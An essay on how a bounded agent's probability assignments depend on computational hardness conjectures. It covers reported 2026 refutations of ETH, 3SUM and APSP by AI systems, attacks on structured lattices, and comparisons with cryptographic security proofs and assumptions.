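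Nobody knows how large $c$ would be, so agents with less time may still be excused for staying uncertain. Nogler and colleagues propose a question about matrices that might be an example. The agent sees two large $n \times n$ matrices and a number, and has to say whether the number is an entry of their product or was chosen at random. Creating the question takes about $n^2$ steps, since computing one entry is quick. The obvious way to answer it, multiplying the matrices, takes at most about $n^{9/4}$ steps with the best known method. If nothing much faster exists, an agent limited to $n^{2.01}$ steps should assign probability 1/2 to each answer, while one with $n^{9/4}$ steps should be nearly certain. Nogler and colleagues could not derive the hardness of this question from any well-studied conjecture, and they stress that matrix multiplication may turn out to take only about $n^2$ steps.

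Alman and colleagues also show that a certain kind of average-case equivalence between $k$-SUM and a related problem about cyclic groups would amount to a faster algorithm for discrete logarithms.

### Four different failures

If someone finds a fast algorithm for discrete logarithms, that candidate one-way function breaks. Agents should then become certain about whether an exponent is in the lower half of its range, but they can keep a credence of 1/2 for the hidden bits of other functions. The general theorems about hard-core bits and pseudorandom generators still hold. MacFie's and Kosoy's definitions of the best efficient credence also stand, but they give a different result for questions about discrete logarithms.

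If no one-way functions exist, every credence of 1/2 that relied on a hard-core bit is wrong, except any that remain right for agents with a fixed time limit. Pseudorandom sequences also become predictable. Suppose a generator stretches a 100-bit seed into a million bits. If one-way functions exist, an efficient agent may incur a total penalty of nearly a million bits. If they don't, an agent that knows the generator can keep the total close to 100 bits, since it only has to learn the seed. The test of forecasters that relies on factoring also stops working. The definitions and existence proofs for logical induction and for Oesterheld and colleagues' standard for bets still hold.

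If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, and the hard problems that remain in Pessiland and Heuristica disappear too. An efficient agent could then be certain of exactly those statements that have a proof of at most $n$ symbols. The Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture would become almost trivially true, because the verifier could decide for itself whether a circuit has the striking property. This assumes, as the Center expects, that hardly any random circuits have it. A bounded agent might still have some excuses, since Dwork and colleagues' weaker lower bound for predictors could hold even then. P = NP is not known to imply that BPP = PSPACE.

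*A finer conjecture fails.* The refutation of ETH is of this kind. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* gives the new algorithms' running time for 3-SAT with $n$ variables as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

If we ignore the hidden constant, the exponent is still about two thirds of $n$ when $n$ is $2^{100}$. An agent limited to polynomial time cannot use such an algorithm, so hard-core bits, pseudorandomness and optimal estimators are unaffected. The main loss among the standards for forecasts is that ETH no longer supports Dwork and colleagues' stronger lower bound for predictors facing tests with oracle access.

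Several further conjectures would have to fail before polynomial-time standards changed. The next is the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, or with any other fixed exponent below 1. If SH fails, the exponent could still have a lower limit above 0. If it has no such limit, 3-SAT might take only quasi-polynomial time, such as $2^{(\log n)^2}$. One-way functions could exist even then, but anyone with quasi-polynomial time could invert them, so an agent with a slightly more generous time limit would have no excuse for failing to do so. P would equal NP only at the last step, if 3-SAT had a polynomial-time algorithm.

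### Could ETH have supported one-way functions?

ETH implies P ≠ NP, but nobody had derived the existence of one-way functions from it. A 2025 paper by Pouria Fallahpour, Alex Grilo, Garazi Muguruza and Mahshid Riahinia made some progress (summarized in Quantum Zeitgeist's *One-Way Functions Linked to Computational Limits and State Generation*). They studied lossy reductions, which translate one problem into another while discarding information about the original input. They proved that either one-way functions exist, or no lossy reduction for a problem can be much faster than the fastest algorithm that solves the problem in the worst case.

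If ETH had been true, a fast enough lossy reduction for 3-SAT would have been enough to prove that one-way functions exist. The either-or theorem does not assume ETH, so it still holds now that ETH has been refuted. But 3-SAT is easier to solve than ETH implied, so a reduction has to be faster than before to give the same conclusion. A polynomial-time reduction would still be fast enough if SH is true.

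There is reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove that one-way functions exist if NP is hard in the worst case. Many reductions are non-adaptive, meaning that all their queries to a supposed inverter are fixed before any answers are returned. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) explains that no such reduction can derive one-way functions from the worst-case hardness of NP unless a hierarchy of complexity classes collapses, which most experts think unlikely. Certain lattice problems are more promising. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* reports that one-way functions exist if these problems are hard in the worst case. That assumption rules out polynomial-time algorithms for those particular problems, and the refutation of ETH does not supply such an algorithm.

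## How often have hardness conjectures turned out false?

In September 2026, most of the famous conjectures about hard problems were still open. By the end of November, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted several and proved two. After OpenAI's first large release, Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

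The table shows where the best-known conjectures stood on December 5, 2026. Two of them concern 3-SAT and related problems. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". In $k$-SAT, each clause has up to $k$ parts.

| Conjecture | What it said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | For some fixed $c > 0$, 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps | Refuted in October by an algorithm that takes $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps |
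| Strong ETH | For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $k$ for which $k$-SAT cannot be solved in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps | Refuted by the same algorithm |
| 3SUM | No algorithm with an exponent below 2 can tell whether three of $n$ numbers add up to 0 | Refuted in October: $n^{1.9992}$ |
| All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) | No algorithm with an exponent below 3 can find the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ points in a network | Refuted in October: $n^{2.9995}$ |
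| Unique games | If each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the other, it is NP-hard to tell systems that are almost entirely satisfiable from systems that are almost entirely unsatisfiable | Proved (released in October) |
| VP ≠ VNP | No formula-like calculation with polynomially many additions and multiplications gives the permanent of a matrix | Proved in November |
| P ≠ NP | Some problems with quickly checkable answers have no efficient algorithm | Open |
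| One-way functions exist | Some function is easy to compute and hard to invert on average | Open |

OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH independently. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). Claude also discovered the algorithm behind the new exponents for 3SUM and APSP, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and extended it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* points out that one relative of strong ETH, the version for clauses of unlimited length, is still open.

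Neither of the two proofs shows that a problem used in cryptography is hard. The unique games theorem shows that a problem is NP-hard, so its hardness still depends on P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s, doesn't depend on that, but it concerns only calculations that use nothing but additions and multiplications. The permanent is like the determinant without the minus signs, so for a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ it is $ad + bc$.

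### One algorithm, many conjectures

Many other conjectures were refuted in the same weeks, but there were fewer separate mistakes than refuted conjectures. Strong ETH implies ETH, so any algorithm that refutes ETH refutes both. Majdoddin (2026) observes in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that a hypothesis about satisfying as many clauses as possible is refuted along with them.

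The 3SUM and APSP conjectures were refuted together because theorists had already shown that both problems reduce to deciding, for every link in a network, whether it belongs to a triangle. Many theorists came to regard this triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, since a fast algorithm for it would refute two well-tested conjectures at once, which seemed very unlikely. If each conjecture had a 90% chance of being true and the two were independent, the chance that the triangle problem was easy would be at most 1%. But the reductions were a reason to doubt that the conjectures were independent, because they showed how a single idea could refute both. Claude found a fast algorithm for networks in which one part is much smaller than the others, which was enough to refute both conjectures.

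Theorists had also tried to use safer hypotheses. In 2022, Timothy Chan, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Yinzhan Xu published a paper on the hardness of triangle problems "under even more believable hypotheses". These included the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses for real numbers, which seemed safer because an algorithm for real numbers has to handle more inputs. Those hypotheses are now false too, because the reduction they had designed as an argument for hardness turned the new algorithm into fast algorithms for real numbers.

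A more independent failure came in November, when *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) used a different approach to 3SUM. That approach also refuted the $k$-SUM hypothesis for every odd $k$, where $k$-SUM is the counterpart of 3SUM for sums of $k$ numbers.

### What becomes of results derived from a false conjecture

Theorems that begin "if ETH is true" no longer support their conclusions, but the conclusions may still be true, as with counting cliques. Another of Fortnow's examples on the blog Computational Complexity is the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether any two of $n$ lists of 0s and 1s never have a 1 in the same place. Strong ETH implied that no algorithm could solve this with a running-time exponent below 2. The failure of Strong ETH removes the argument for this bound but doesn't provide a faster algorithm.

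A reduction from 3SUM to another problem turns a fast algorithm for that problem into one for 3SUM, but a fast algorithm for 3SUM need not help with the other problem. When reductions run both ways, a faster algorithm for either problem gives one for the other. Such reductions connect APSP and tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare the folded shapes of RNA molecules, so tree edit distance now has a faster algorithm, also with an exponent of 2.9995.

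For ETH, much depends on how many variables a translation into 3-SAT needs. According to Fortnow, the new algorithm does not speed up the traveling salesman problem, whose best algorithm still takes roughly $2^n$ steps. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several problems in the same position, most of which ask for a connected set of points in a network. The natural way to require connectedness in 3-SAT takes about $n \log n$ variables. With that many variables, the new running time has an exponent of roughly $n\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$, which is worse than the exponent of $n$ for trying every set.

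Many lower bounds also still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which the new algorithms do not refute. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ steps when the formula can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines, and the older hypothesis still rules out $2^{n^{0.49}}$ steps. The older hypothesis is too coarse to preserve bounds that differ only by a logarithm in the exponent, so theorists have proposed separate conjectures for some of those.

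### How large an input has to be

The new exponents for 3SUM and APSP are barely below the old ones. For 3SUM on a billion numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is only about 1.6% less than $n^2$, even if we ignore the larger constant factors the new algorithm probably has. The saving reaches a factor of 2 for $2^{1250}$ numbers in 3SUM and for a network of $2^{2000}$ points in APSP.

The algorithms for 3-SAT are even further from practical use. Szeider calculated that the OpenAI version that attains the bound in the table tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and that OpenAI's main version does so below $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms.

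Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones, which are faster than exhaustive search. On formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm first became faster at counting solutions at about $2^{33858}$ clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lowered this threshold to about $2^{420}$. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate fell from $2^{2.2\cdot 10^{12}}$ variables to $2^{8.6\cdot 10^{9}}$. Using a model that counts only the main term of the running time, Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, so better constants cannot bring the threshold down to practical sizes. Fortnow predicts on Computational Complexity that the method will never beat the SAT solvers that engineers already use.

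All these refutations concern asymptotic claims, which are about growth as inputs get ever larger. None of them refutes a concrete claim such as "nobody can solve a typical 3-SAT problem with this many variables in a year". An agent using an actual machine to answer a specific question therefore has the same excuse for not knowing the answer as it had before these refutations.

### Structured lattices

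Cryptographers state their hardness assumptions both asymptotically and concretely. The post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, rely on problems about lattices with a repeating algebraic structure. The structure keeps the keys short, but it also gives an attacker something to exploit. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, which undercuts one of the asymptotic assumptions.

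Anthropic had briefed several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps for a fixed number of structured blocks of size $n$. If the number of steps is exactly $n^{\log_2 n}$, for example, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises it from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$, whereas $2^n$ would rise from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. Making the blocks larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

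The real algorithm needs far more operations than this illustration. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are already hopeless in practice. Both standards also keep $n$ at 256 and gain security by adding blocks. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson noted that the number of operations grows exponentially in a power of the number of blocks, so the effect on encryption may depend on whether someone can reduce that growth. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) concludes that the algorithm does not affect the security of deployed systems.

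The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which refutes the expectation that any attack would take far longer. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, thinks that nobody can still consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers. But the usual formal assumption, that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves them, still stands, because quasi-polynomial time is longer than polynomial time. Under a standard of belief that excuses ignorance only of what no polynomial-time procedure could find out, the algorithm changes no credence.

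The refutation of ETH also affects lattices. CIRG mentions separate attacks that use OpenAI's algorithm against structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time.

In the same batch of papers, Anthropic reported finding no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use lattices without the extra structure, and no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems of either kind. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind the unstructured systems. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security. Such evidence is unusual because researchers seldom report failed attacks.

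### Weaknesses that nobody has named

On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged organizations to upgrade their encryption immediately. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that this followed private warnings from AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the warnings in a joint statement and said the weaknesses they had found are unrelated to the lattice papers. They are not publishing their methods.

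Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, noted on December 3 that no AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA, which relies on factoring, or similar systems. The statement of December 5 did not change this. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a famous conjecture has failed or only an assumption about one design, or whether the weakness matters at the key sizes in use. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the companies have moved the replacement of their own cryptography forward by several years, which suggests that they take the weakness seriously.

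This case would be the most relevant to a bounded agent's credences about hidden bits, but the public record contains the least information about it.

### False alarms

Some claimed refutations of hardness conjectures have themselves been wrong. In April 2024, Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) to have a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain approximation problems on all lattices, including unstructured ones. Chen withdrew the claim because one step contained an error. While experts were still checking it, Schneier quoted a reminder in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) that earlier algorithms of this kind had turned out to be wrong or to work only in simple special cases.

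In August 2026, Daniel Simon, a cryptographer at Amazon's cloud computing division, claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. fprox (2026), in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, explains that a correct algorithm would have threatened some of the new post-quantum standards, because researchers had linked lattice problems to the dihedral coset problem. The claim lasted less than two weeks. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that the algorithm itself cannot work, so correcting Simon's argument would not fix it.

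Someone who gave up on lattices at each announcement would have been wrong twice, but someone who learned to ignore such announcements would have been unprepared for Anthropic's result in November. Computer-checked proofs make it easier for outsiders to judge such claims. The refutations of ETH, 3SUM and APSP came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should, as Szeider did for OpenAI's result. The verified statement is correct, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

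### What evidence anyone had

Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, wrote down his reasons for believing these conjectures about two years before they were refuted. He published the old text there in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) and said that its being out of date was the point.

Besides his own opinion, Gasarch gave two reasons to believe P ≠ NP. The first was that many people had looked for efficient algorithms for NP-complete problems and found none. The second, which he found more convincing, was that an efficient algorithm for any one of them would make *every* problem in NP easy. For 3SUM, APSP and ETH, he could offer only the first kind of reason. About 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM, and a similar number to APSP, but no theorem connects either to a class as broad as NP. He wished for such a theorem but doubted one could exist.

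The three conjectures that failed were those for which Gasarch admitted he had weaker evidence. This fits his ranking, though three related cases cannot confirm it. The second reason also depends partly on the first. The fact that an efficient algorithm would make all of NP easy is evidence against such an algorithm only for someone who already believes that some problem in NP is hard. Part of that belief comes from the many people who have failed on thousands of different problems, often without thinking about P versus NP. Their many failures are stronger evidence than a few would be only if they tried different ideas.

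Theorists also had evidence that Gasarch did not list, namely proofs that certain types of algorithm cannot do better. For example, any 3SUM algorithm that only checks the signs of sums of three input numbers (with fixed multipliers) needs about $n^2$ checks. Such a lower bound is evidence about all algorithms only if the type it covers includes the best ones, and the new algorithms do not belong to this type.

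Failure to find faster algorithms turned out to be weaker evidence of hardness than it seemed. Claude's algorithm for 3SUM and APSP modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity of Arnold Schönhage's from 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar modifications of other methods, without success. Chan, Itakura and colleagues then solved 3SUM in about five pages, using a technique published in 2010 for a different purpose. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass refuted ETH in 18 pages, a month after the first proofs. Short arguments are easier to find once people know the answer, but for years experts had missed some that were within their reach.

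A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that someone starts at 50% on whether a problem is hard, and believes that experts would have found a fast algorithm with probability 95% if one existed. The experts' failure then raises the credence in hardness to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 95\%.$$

If the experts' chance of success was only 60%, the same failure supports a credence of about 71%. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to every conjecture supported mainly by failed attempts to refute it.

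### Vardi and Fortnow in 2016

Ten years earlier, computer scientists had argued about whether to rely on such conjectures. In an editor's letter in *Communications of the ACM*, Moshe Vardi wrote of the "moral hazard" of complexity-theoretic assumptions. Fortnow was replying to this letter when he defended such assumptions on Computational Complexity and predicted that nobody would disprove them soon. He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in the strongest ones, including the unique games conjecture and strong ETH, but thought they still suggested that the problems concerned were extremely hard.

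According to Fortnow, Vardi did not dispute any of this. Vardi objected to press coverage that oversold the results, such as reports that nobody could improve the standard algorithm for edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into another. Fortnow agreed that scientists should not mislead reporters, but argued that slightly inaccurate stories are worth having if they interest the public. One reader of the blog replied that equating polynomial time with practical speed is more than slightly inaccurate.

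Fortnow and Vardi both have some claim to have been right. Of the two conjectures Fortnow named, one is now false and the other is a theorem, which fits his remark about incomplete confidence. His forecast held for ten years, then failed because of a kind of research that hardly anyone predicted in 2016. Vardi's complaint has held up better than the stories he criticized. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk had put the condition "unless SETH is false" in the title of their paper on edit distance. Readers who remembered it knew in October 2026 exactly which reason for their belief they had lost, while readers of a headline that called improvement impossible had no stated condition for reconsidering.

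### What the record supports

Gasarch counted himself "1-for-4" on his favorite assumptions, with unique games as the one success. False hardness conjectures are easier to settle than true ones, so his record doesn't imply that 75% of them are false. Refuting a conjecture requires finding an algorithm, but proving one usually requires a strong lower bound, and theorists have few methods for those. A list of settled conjectures will therefore overrepresent false ones, even if most conjectures are true. Unique games is less of an exception than it looks, because its proof needed a reduction rather than an unconditional lower bound.

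People also notice refuted conjectures more than ones that survive. The refutation of ETH made headlines, but when an AI system spends a week attacking a conjecture and finds nothing, the attempt goes unreported. Fortnow wrote that OpenAI's system had solved under 10% of the problems given to it. The release covered 372 major open problems, so the full list must have contained more than 3,700. Nobody can turn the successes into a rate without knowing how many of the other problems were hardness conjectures and how hard the system tried to solve them.

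Secrecy, by contrast, could make the public list of failed cryptographic assumptions too short. A person who breaks a deployed system may have good reasons to keep quiet, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing about the details, and an intelligence agency might not disclose the break at all.

The record is better evidence about which kind of claim fails, namely one that leaves no room for even a small improvement. The conjectures about 3SUM and APSP said that the exponent of a textbook algorithm was the best possible, so lowering it by less than a thousandth was enough to refute them. ETH was just as exact, and failed as soon as the exponent for 3-SAT grew a little more slowly than $n$. Gasarch suggests replacing the 3SUM conjecture with the claim that no algorithm beats $n^{1.5}$, and jokes that this should last until an AI finds one that takes $n^{1.499999}$. His version is safer because it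 leaves a wide margin, but the new exponent has no more theory behind it than the old one had.

Refuting P ≠ NP would require an algorithm that cuts the time for 3-SAT from nearly exponential to polynomial. Nothing published in 2026 comes close, so the refutations are evidence against P ≠ NP mainly because they show that experts can overlook algorithms. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after ETH was refuted, which seems about right.

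Confidence that one-way functions exist should fall somewhat more, because their existence is a stronger claim and the same oversight could affect it in more ways. Refuting it would still require every candidate to fail. Confidence in any single candidate, such as discrete logarithms, should fall further, because one algorithm would be enough to break it. Since December 5, anyone outside the two companies and the government has had to allow that somebody may already have such an algorithm.

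## How does this compare with resting a security proof on the same assumption?

An agent that keeps assigning probability 1/2 to hidden bits relies on a conjecture that could fail without warning, as does everyone who sends a password over the internet. Cryptographers have argued for decades about which conjectures deserve such trust and what to do when one fails, and some of their answers can be used in a theory of belief.

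### From a forger to a solver

A security proof gives a reduction that turns any successful attacker on a scheme into a solver for a problem that people believe to be hard. Naor explains in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* that the reduction establishes only that either the scheme is secure or the hardness assumption is false.

Full Domain Hash, a signature scheme by Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, is a simple example. The signer publishes a function $f$ that anyone can compute but only she can invert, using a secret key. In the RSA version, $f(x)$ is the remainder when $x^e$ is divided by $N$, the product of two secret primes. She signs a message $m$ by hashing it to a number $h(m)$ and publishing the $s$ for which $f(s) = h(m)$. Anyone can check the signature by computing $f(s)$.

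Suppose you have a program that forges signatures, and you want to invert $f$ at some number $y$. The proof treats the hash function as a random function, so the forger has to request every hash value it uses, and you supply the answers. You answer one request, chosen at random, with $y$. For each of the others, you pick a random $s$ and answer $f(s)$. All the answers look equally random to the forger. If it requests a signature on one of the other messages, you already have the right $s$. If it then forges a signature on the message whose hash value is $y$, that signature is the number that $f$ maps to $y$.

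With $q$ requests, you picked the right message with probability $1/q$, so you may have to run the forger about $q$ times. (Each time, you disguise $y$ by multiplying it by $r^e$ for a random $r$, then divide the forged signature by $r$.) A forger that takes $t$ steps therefore lets you invert $f$ in about $tq$ steps.

### How a loose reduction weakens the guarantee

An asymptotic theorem can omit the factor $q$ because $q$ is at most a polynomial. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, credit Bellare and Rogaway with popularizing a "practice-oriented" approach that keeps track of such factors. In this approach, called concrete security, a theorem states how many steps and requests an attacker may use and the attacker's greatest possible chance of success.

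Suppose the fastest way to invert $f$ takes $2^{128}$ steps, or about $10^{19}$ years at a trillion steps per second. If a forger took $t$ steps and requested $q$ hash values, $tq$ would have to be at least $2^{128}$. But forgers can compute hash values on their own machines, so $q$ could be almost as large as $t$. The theorem then guarantees only that a forgery takes at least $2^{64}$ steps, or about seven months at the same speed.

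Jean-Sébastien Coron improved the reduction for RSA without changing the scheme or the key. The loss now depends on the number of signatures the forger obtains, which the signer can limit. With a billion signatures, the guarantee is about $2^{98}$ steps, ignoring a small constant factor, and the time rises from seven months to ten billion years.

A loose reduction doesn't mean that an attack exists. Koblitz and Menezes note that someone may find a tighter proof, as Coron did, or that a tight proof may need a stronger assumption. There may also be a convincing informal argument that the gap is harmless, or the gap may reflect a real weakness. In one of their examples, the security of a pseudorandom generator rests on factoring. People had used an asymptotic theorem to justify taking nine bits from each step of the generator with a 768-bit key. When Koblitz and Menezes put those numbers into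 the best concrete version of the theorem, one bound on the attacker's running time came out as a large negative number, so it guaranteed nothing.

### The same argument for a credence

Blum and Micali's argument for 1/2 has the same logical form as the security proof, with a predictor in place of the forger. Either no efficient agent can guess with better than 1/2 accuracy whether a hidden exponent lies in the lower half of its range, or discrete logarithms are easy to compute.

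The credence therefore has a concrete version too. A predictor that takes $t$ steps and beats guessing by $\epsilon$ gives a discrete-logarithm algorithm that takes about $tn^3/\epsilon$ steps for an $n$-bit prime. For a 600-digit prime, $n^3$ is about $2^{33}$. Suppose that computing a logarithm takes $2^{112}$ steps. A predictor that is right 51% of the time then needs at least

$$\frac{0.01 \times 2^{112}}{2^{33}} \approx 6 \times 10^{21}$$

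steps per question, or 190 years at a trillion steps per second. For an edge of one in a million, the minimum falls to a week. An agent that can spend a month on each question gets no guarantee from the theorem that such a small edge is out of reach, although nobody knows how to obtain it. "No efficient procedure could do better" hides this, just as it hides the factor $q$ in a security proof.

### Which assumptions deserve trust?

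Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who can prove her new signature scheme secure if she assumes that nobody can forge signatures for its new components, even after seeing many examples. Her colleague Bob wonders whether this assumption is any weaker than the claim that the scheme is secure. Naor responds by classifying assumptions by how someone could show that they are false. Ideally, the designer could publish a short puzzle that somebody can solve if the assumption is false, and anyone could quickly check the solution.

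Even for factoring, designing a puzzle to test the assumption takes some care. Suppose the assumption is that no fast algorithm factors more than one in a trillion products of two large primes. A fast algorithm that factors two in a trillion would refute it, but would almost certainly fail on a single number chosen as the puzzle. A list of several trillion numbers would include some that it can factor, but would be far too long to publish. Naor instead publishes a short condition that a huge number of products satisfy, and accepts the factors of any of them as a solution.

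This leads to four groups of assumptions:

- *Efficiently falsifiable.* A short puzzle is enough. Factoring and discrete logarithms belong here.
- *Falsifiable.* The puzzle may have to grow in proportion to the rarity of the successes. Naor puts the RSA assumption here, and also the claim that a given generator is pseudorandom.
- *Somewhat falsifiable.* The judge may have to run the attacker's program.
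- *None of these.* One assumption states that anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must know a certain exponent. A program that produces such pairs doesn't refute this, because it is hard to show that nobody could extract the exponent from the program.

On this classification, the case for 1/2 does well. A trusted person could test the credence directly by publishing 40,000 lower-half questions and keeping the answers secret. Someone who was right 51% of the time would be four standard deviations above chance. Blum and Micali's reduction allows a simpler test, which is to ask for the logarithms themselves, so nobody has to keep the answers secret. Naor considers a security proof interesting if it replaces a claim that is hard to falsify with an assumption that is easy to falsify, as their reduction does.

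Other conjectures behind standards of belief are harder to falsify. Only a proof, not a solved puzzle, could have exposed the failure of ETH, because the new algorithms save no time on any input that fits in a computer. The Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture seems to belong in Naor's last group, because a refutation would have to rule out every possible verifier.

Not all cryptographers followed Naor's advice. Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, complained of a "menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems" behind new protocols. *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, notes for a 2013 panel at the Weizmann Institute, pointed to complexity theory as an example to follow and called it "pathetic" that cryptographers needed a lesson from another field. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, defended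 proofs because they saw no other basis for comparing schemes, but added that a proof is only as good as its assumption. They wanted assumptions that make sense independently of the scheme they support.

That worry proved justified in 2026 for HAWK, a candidate for a new US signature standard. Saarinen (2026) writes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over the years while the assumptions under them became less clean. The designers introduced a special problem to prove that nobody could forge signatures, and later had to patch it. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that used a previously hidden symmetry to recover the secret key. The attack still takes exponential time, but for HAWK's parameter $n = 512$ it works with lattices of dimension 257, whereas the designers had based their security estimates on dimension 1,024. The designers withdrew HAWK the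 next day.

Public challenges have had mixed success as evidence. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered prizes in 2023 and 2024 for breaking small versions of the McEliece encryption system. When the contest ended, the hardest version anyone had broken was labeled 83. In August 2026, Saarinen reported breaking the version labeled 252 in about six minutes on a laptop, with a method discovered through experiments with AI. The labels measure only how long a naive search would take, and the method works only for certain parameters, not for the standardized system. Still, the unclaimed prizes were mainly evidence about the methods people had in 2024, rather than about how hard the problems were.

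Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, not from the absence of attacks. This is a better rule than counting the years a system has gone unbroken, but the value of scrutiny depends on the attackers' skill, which has improved very quickly.

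### Quarrels over the word "proof"

In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography. They later called "provable security" an oxymoron and preferred the word "argument", which invites questions. They also concede that a proof is useful because it rules out whole categories of attack and makes designers state exactly what they claim.

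Their Bluetooth example shows how a correct theorem can fail to describe the actual system. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published a proof that two devices could safely agree on a secret key. The devices exchange points on a curve, then compare a short code to check that nobody has tampered with the points. In Lindell's proof the code depended on both coordinates of each point, but in real devices it depended only on the first. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could change the second coordinates unnoticed and, a quarter of the time, make both devices settle on a key of zero.

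A longer dispute concerned HMAC, a widely used method of tagging a message so that the recipient can check who sent it. In 2006, Bellare proved a theorem about a close relative of HMAC and concluded that, with the hash function SHA-1 and messages of up to about a million blocks, it was secure for about $2^{60}$ queries. Koblitz and Menezes objected in 2012 that the reduction uses a pair of messages that exists but that nobody could find. The assumption then has to hold even against attackers who are given such information without having to find it, and those attackers have better methods. Accounting for those methods lowered the guarantee to at most $2^{30}$ queries.

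*The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein 2012) collects some of the replies. Lindell insisted that "there is NO FLAW here whatsoever", because Bellare had proved the theorem in a model that allows such advice. Bellare told Koblitz that concrete security always involves advice of this kind. Lindell was right about the theorem, but it did not imply the figure of $2^{60}$, as Koblitz and Menezes had argued.

The same issue arises for beliefs, because Finzi and colleagues' theorems about pseudorandom data assume security against attackers with advice. As Koblitz and Menezes point out, this strengthens the assumption as well as the conclusion, and decades of failed attacks with ordinary algorithms are weaker evidence for the stronger assumption. An agent that only wants to know whether its own methods could do better than 1/2 doesn't need it.

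### Where the two cases differ

| | Security proof | Credence of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee, if the assumption is true | No attacker with limited time breaks the scheme, except with tiny probability | No agent with limited time scores noticeably better on average |
| Who chooses the questions | The user draws the key at random, and the attacker may choose messages | Nature, or whoever asks |
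| Who loses if the assumption fails | Users, most of whom have never heard of it | The agent, if it bets, and anyone who relies on its forecasts |
| How failure shows | Through a published attack, a discovered forgery or not at all | Through a published method, a long run of losses or not at all |
| Past results | Attackers can read messages they have recorded | The agent can revise its credences, but settled bets stay settled |
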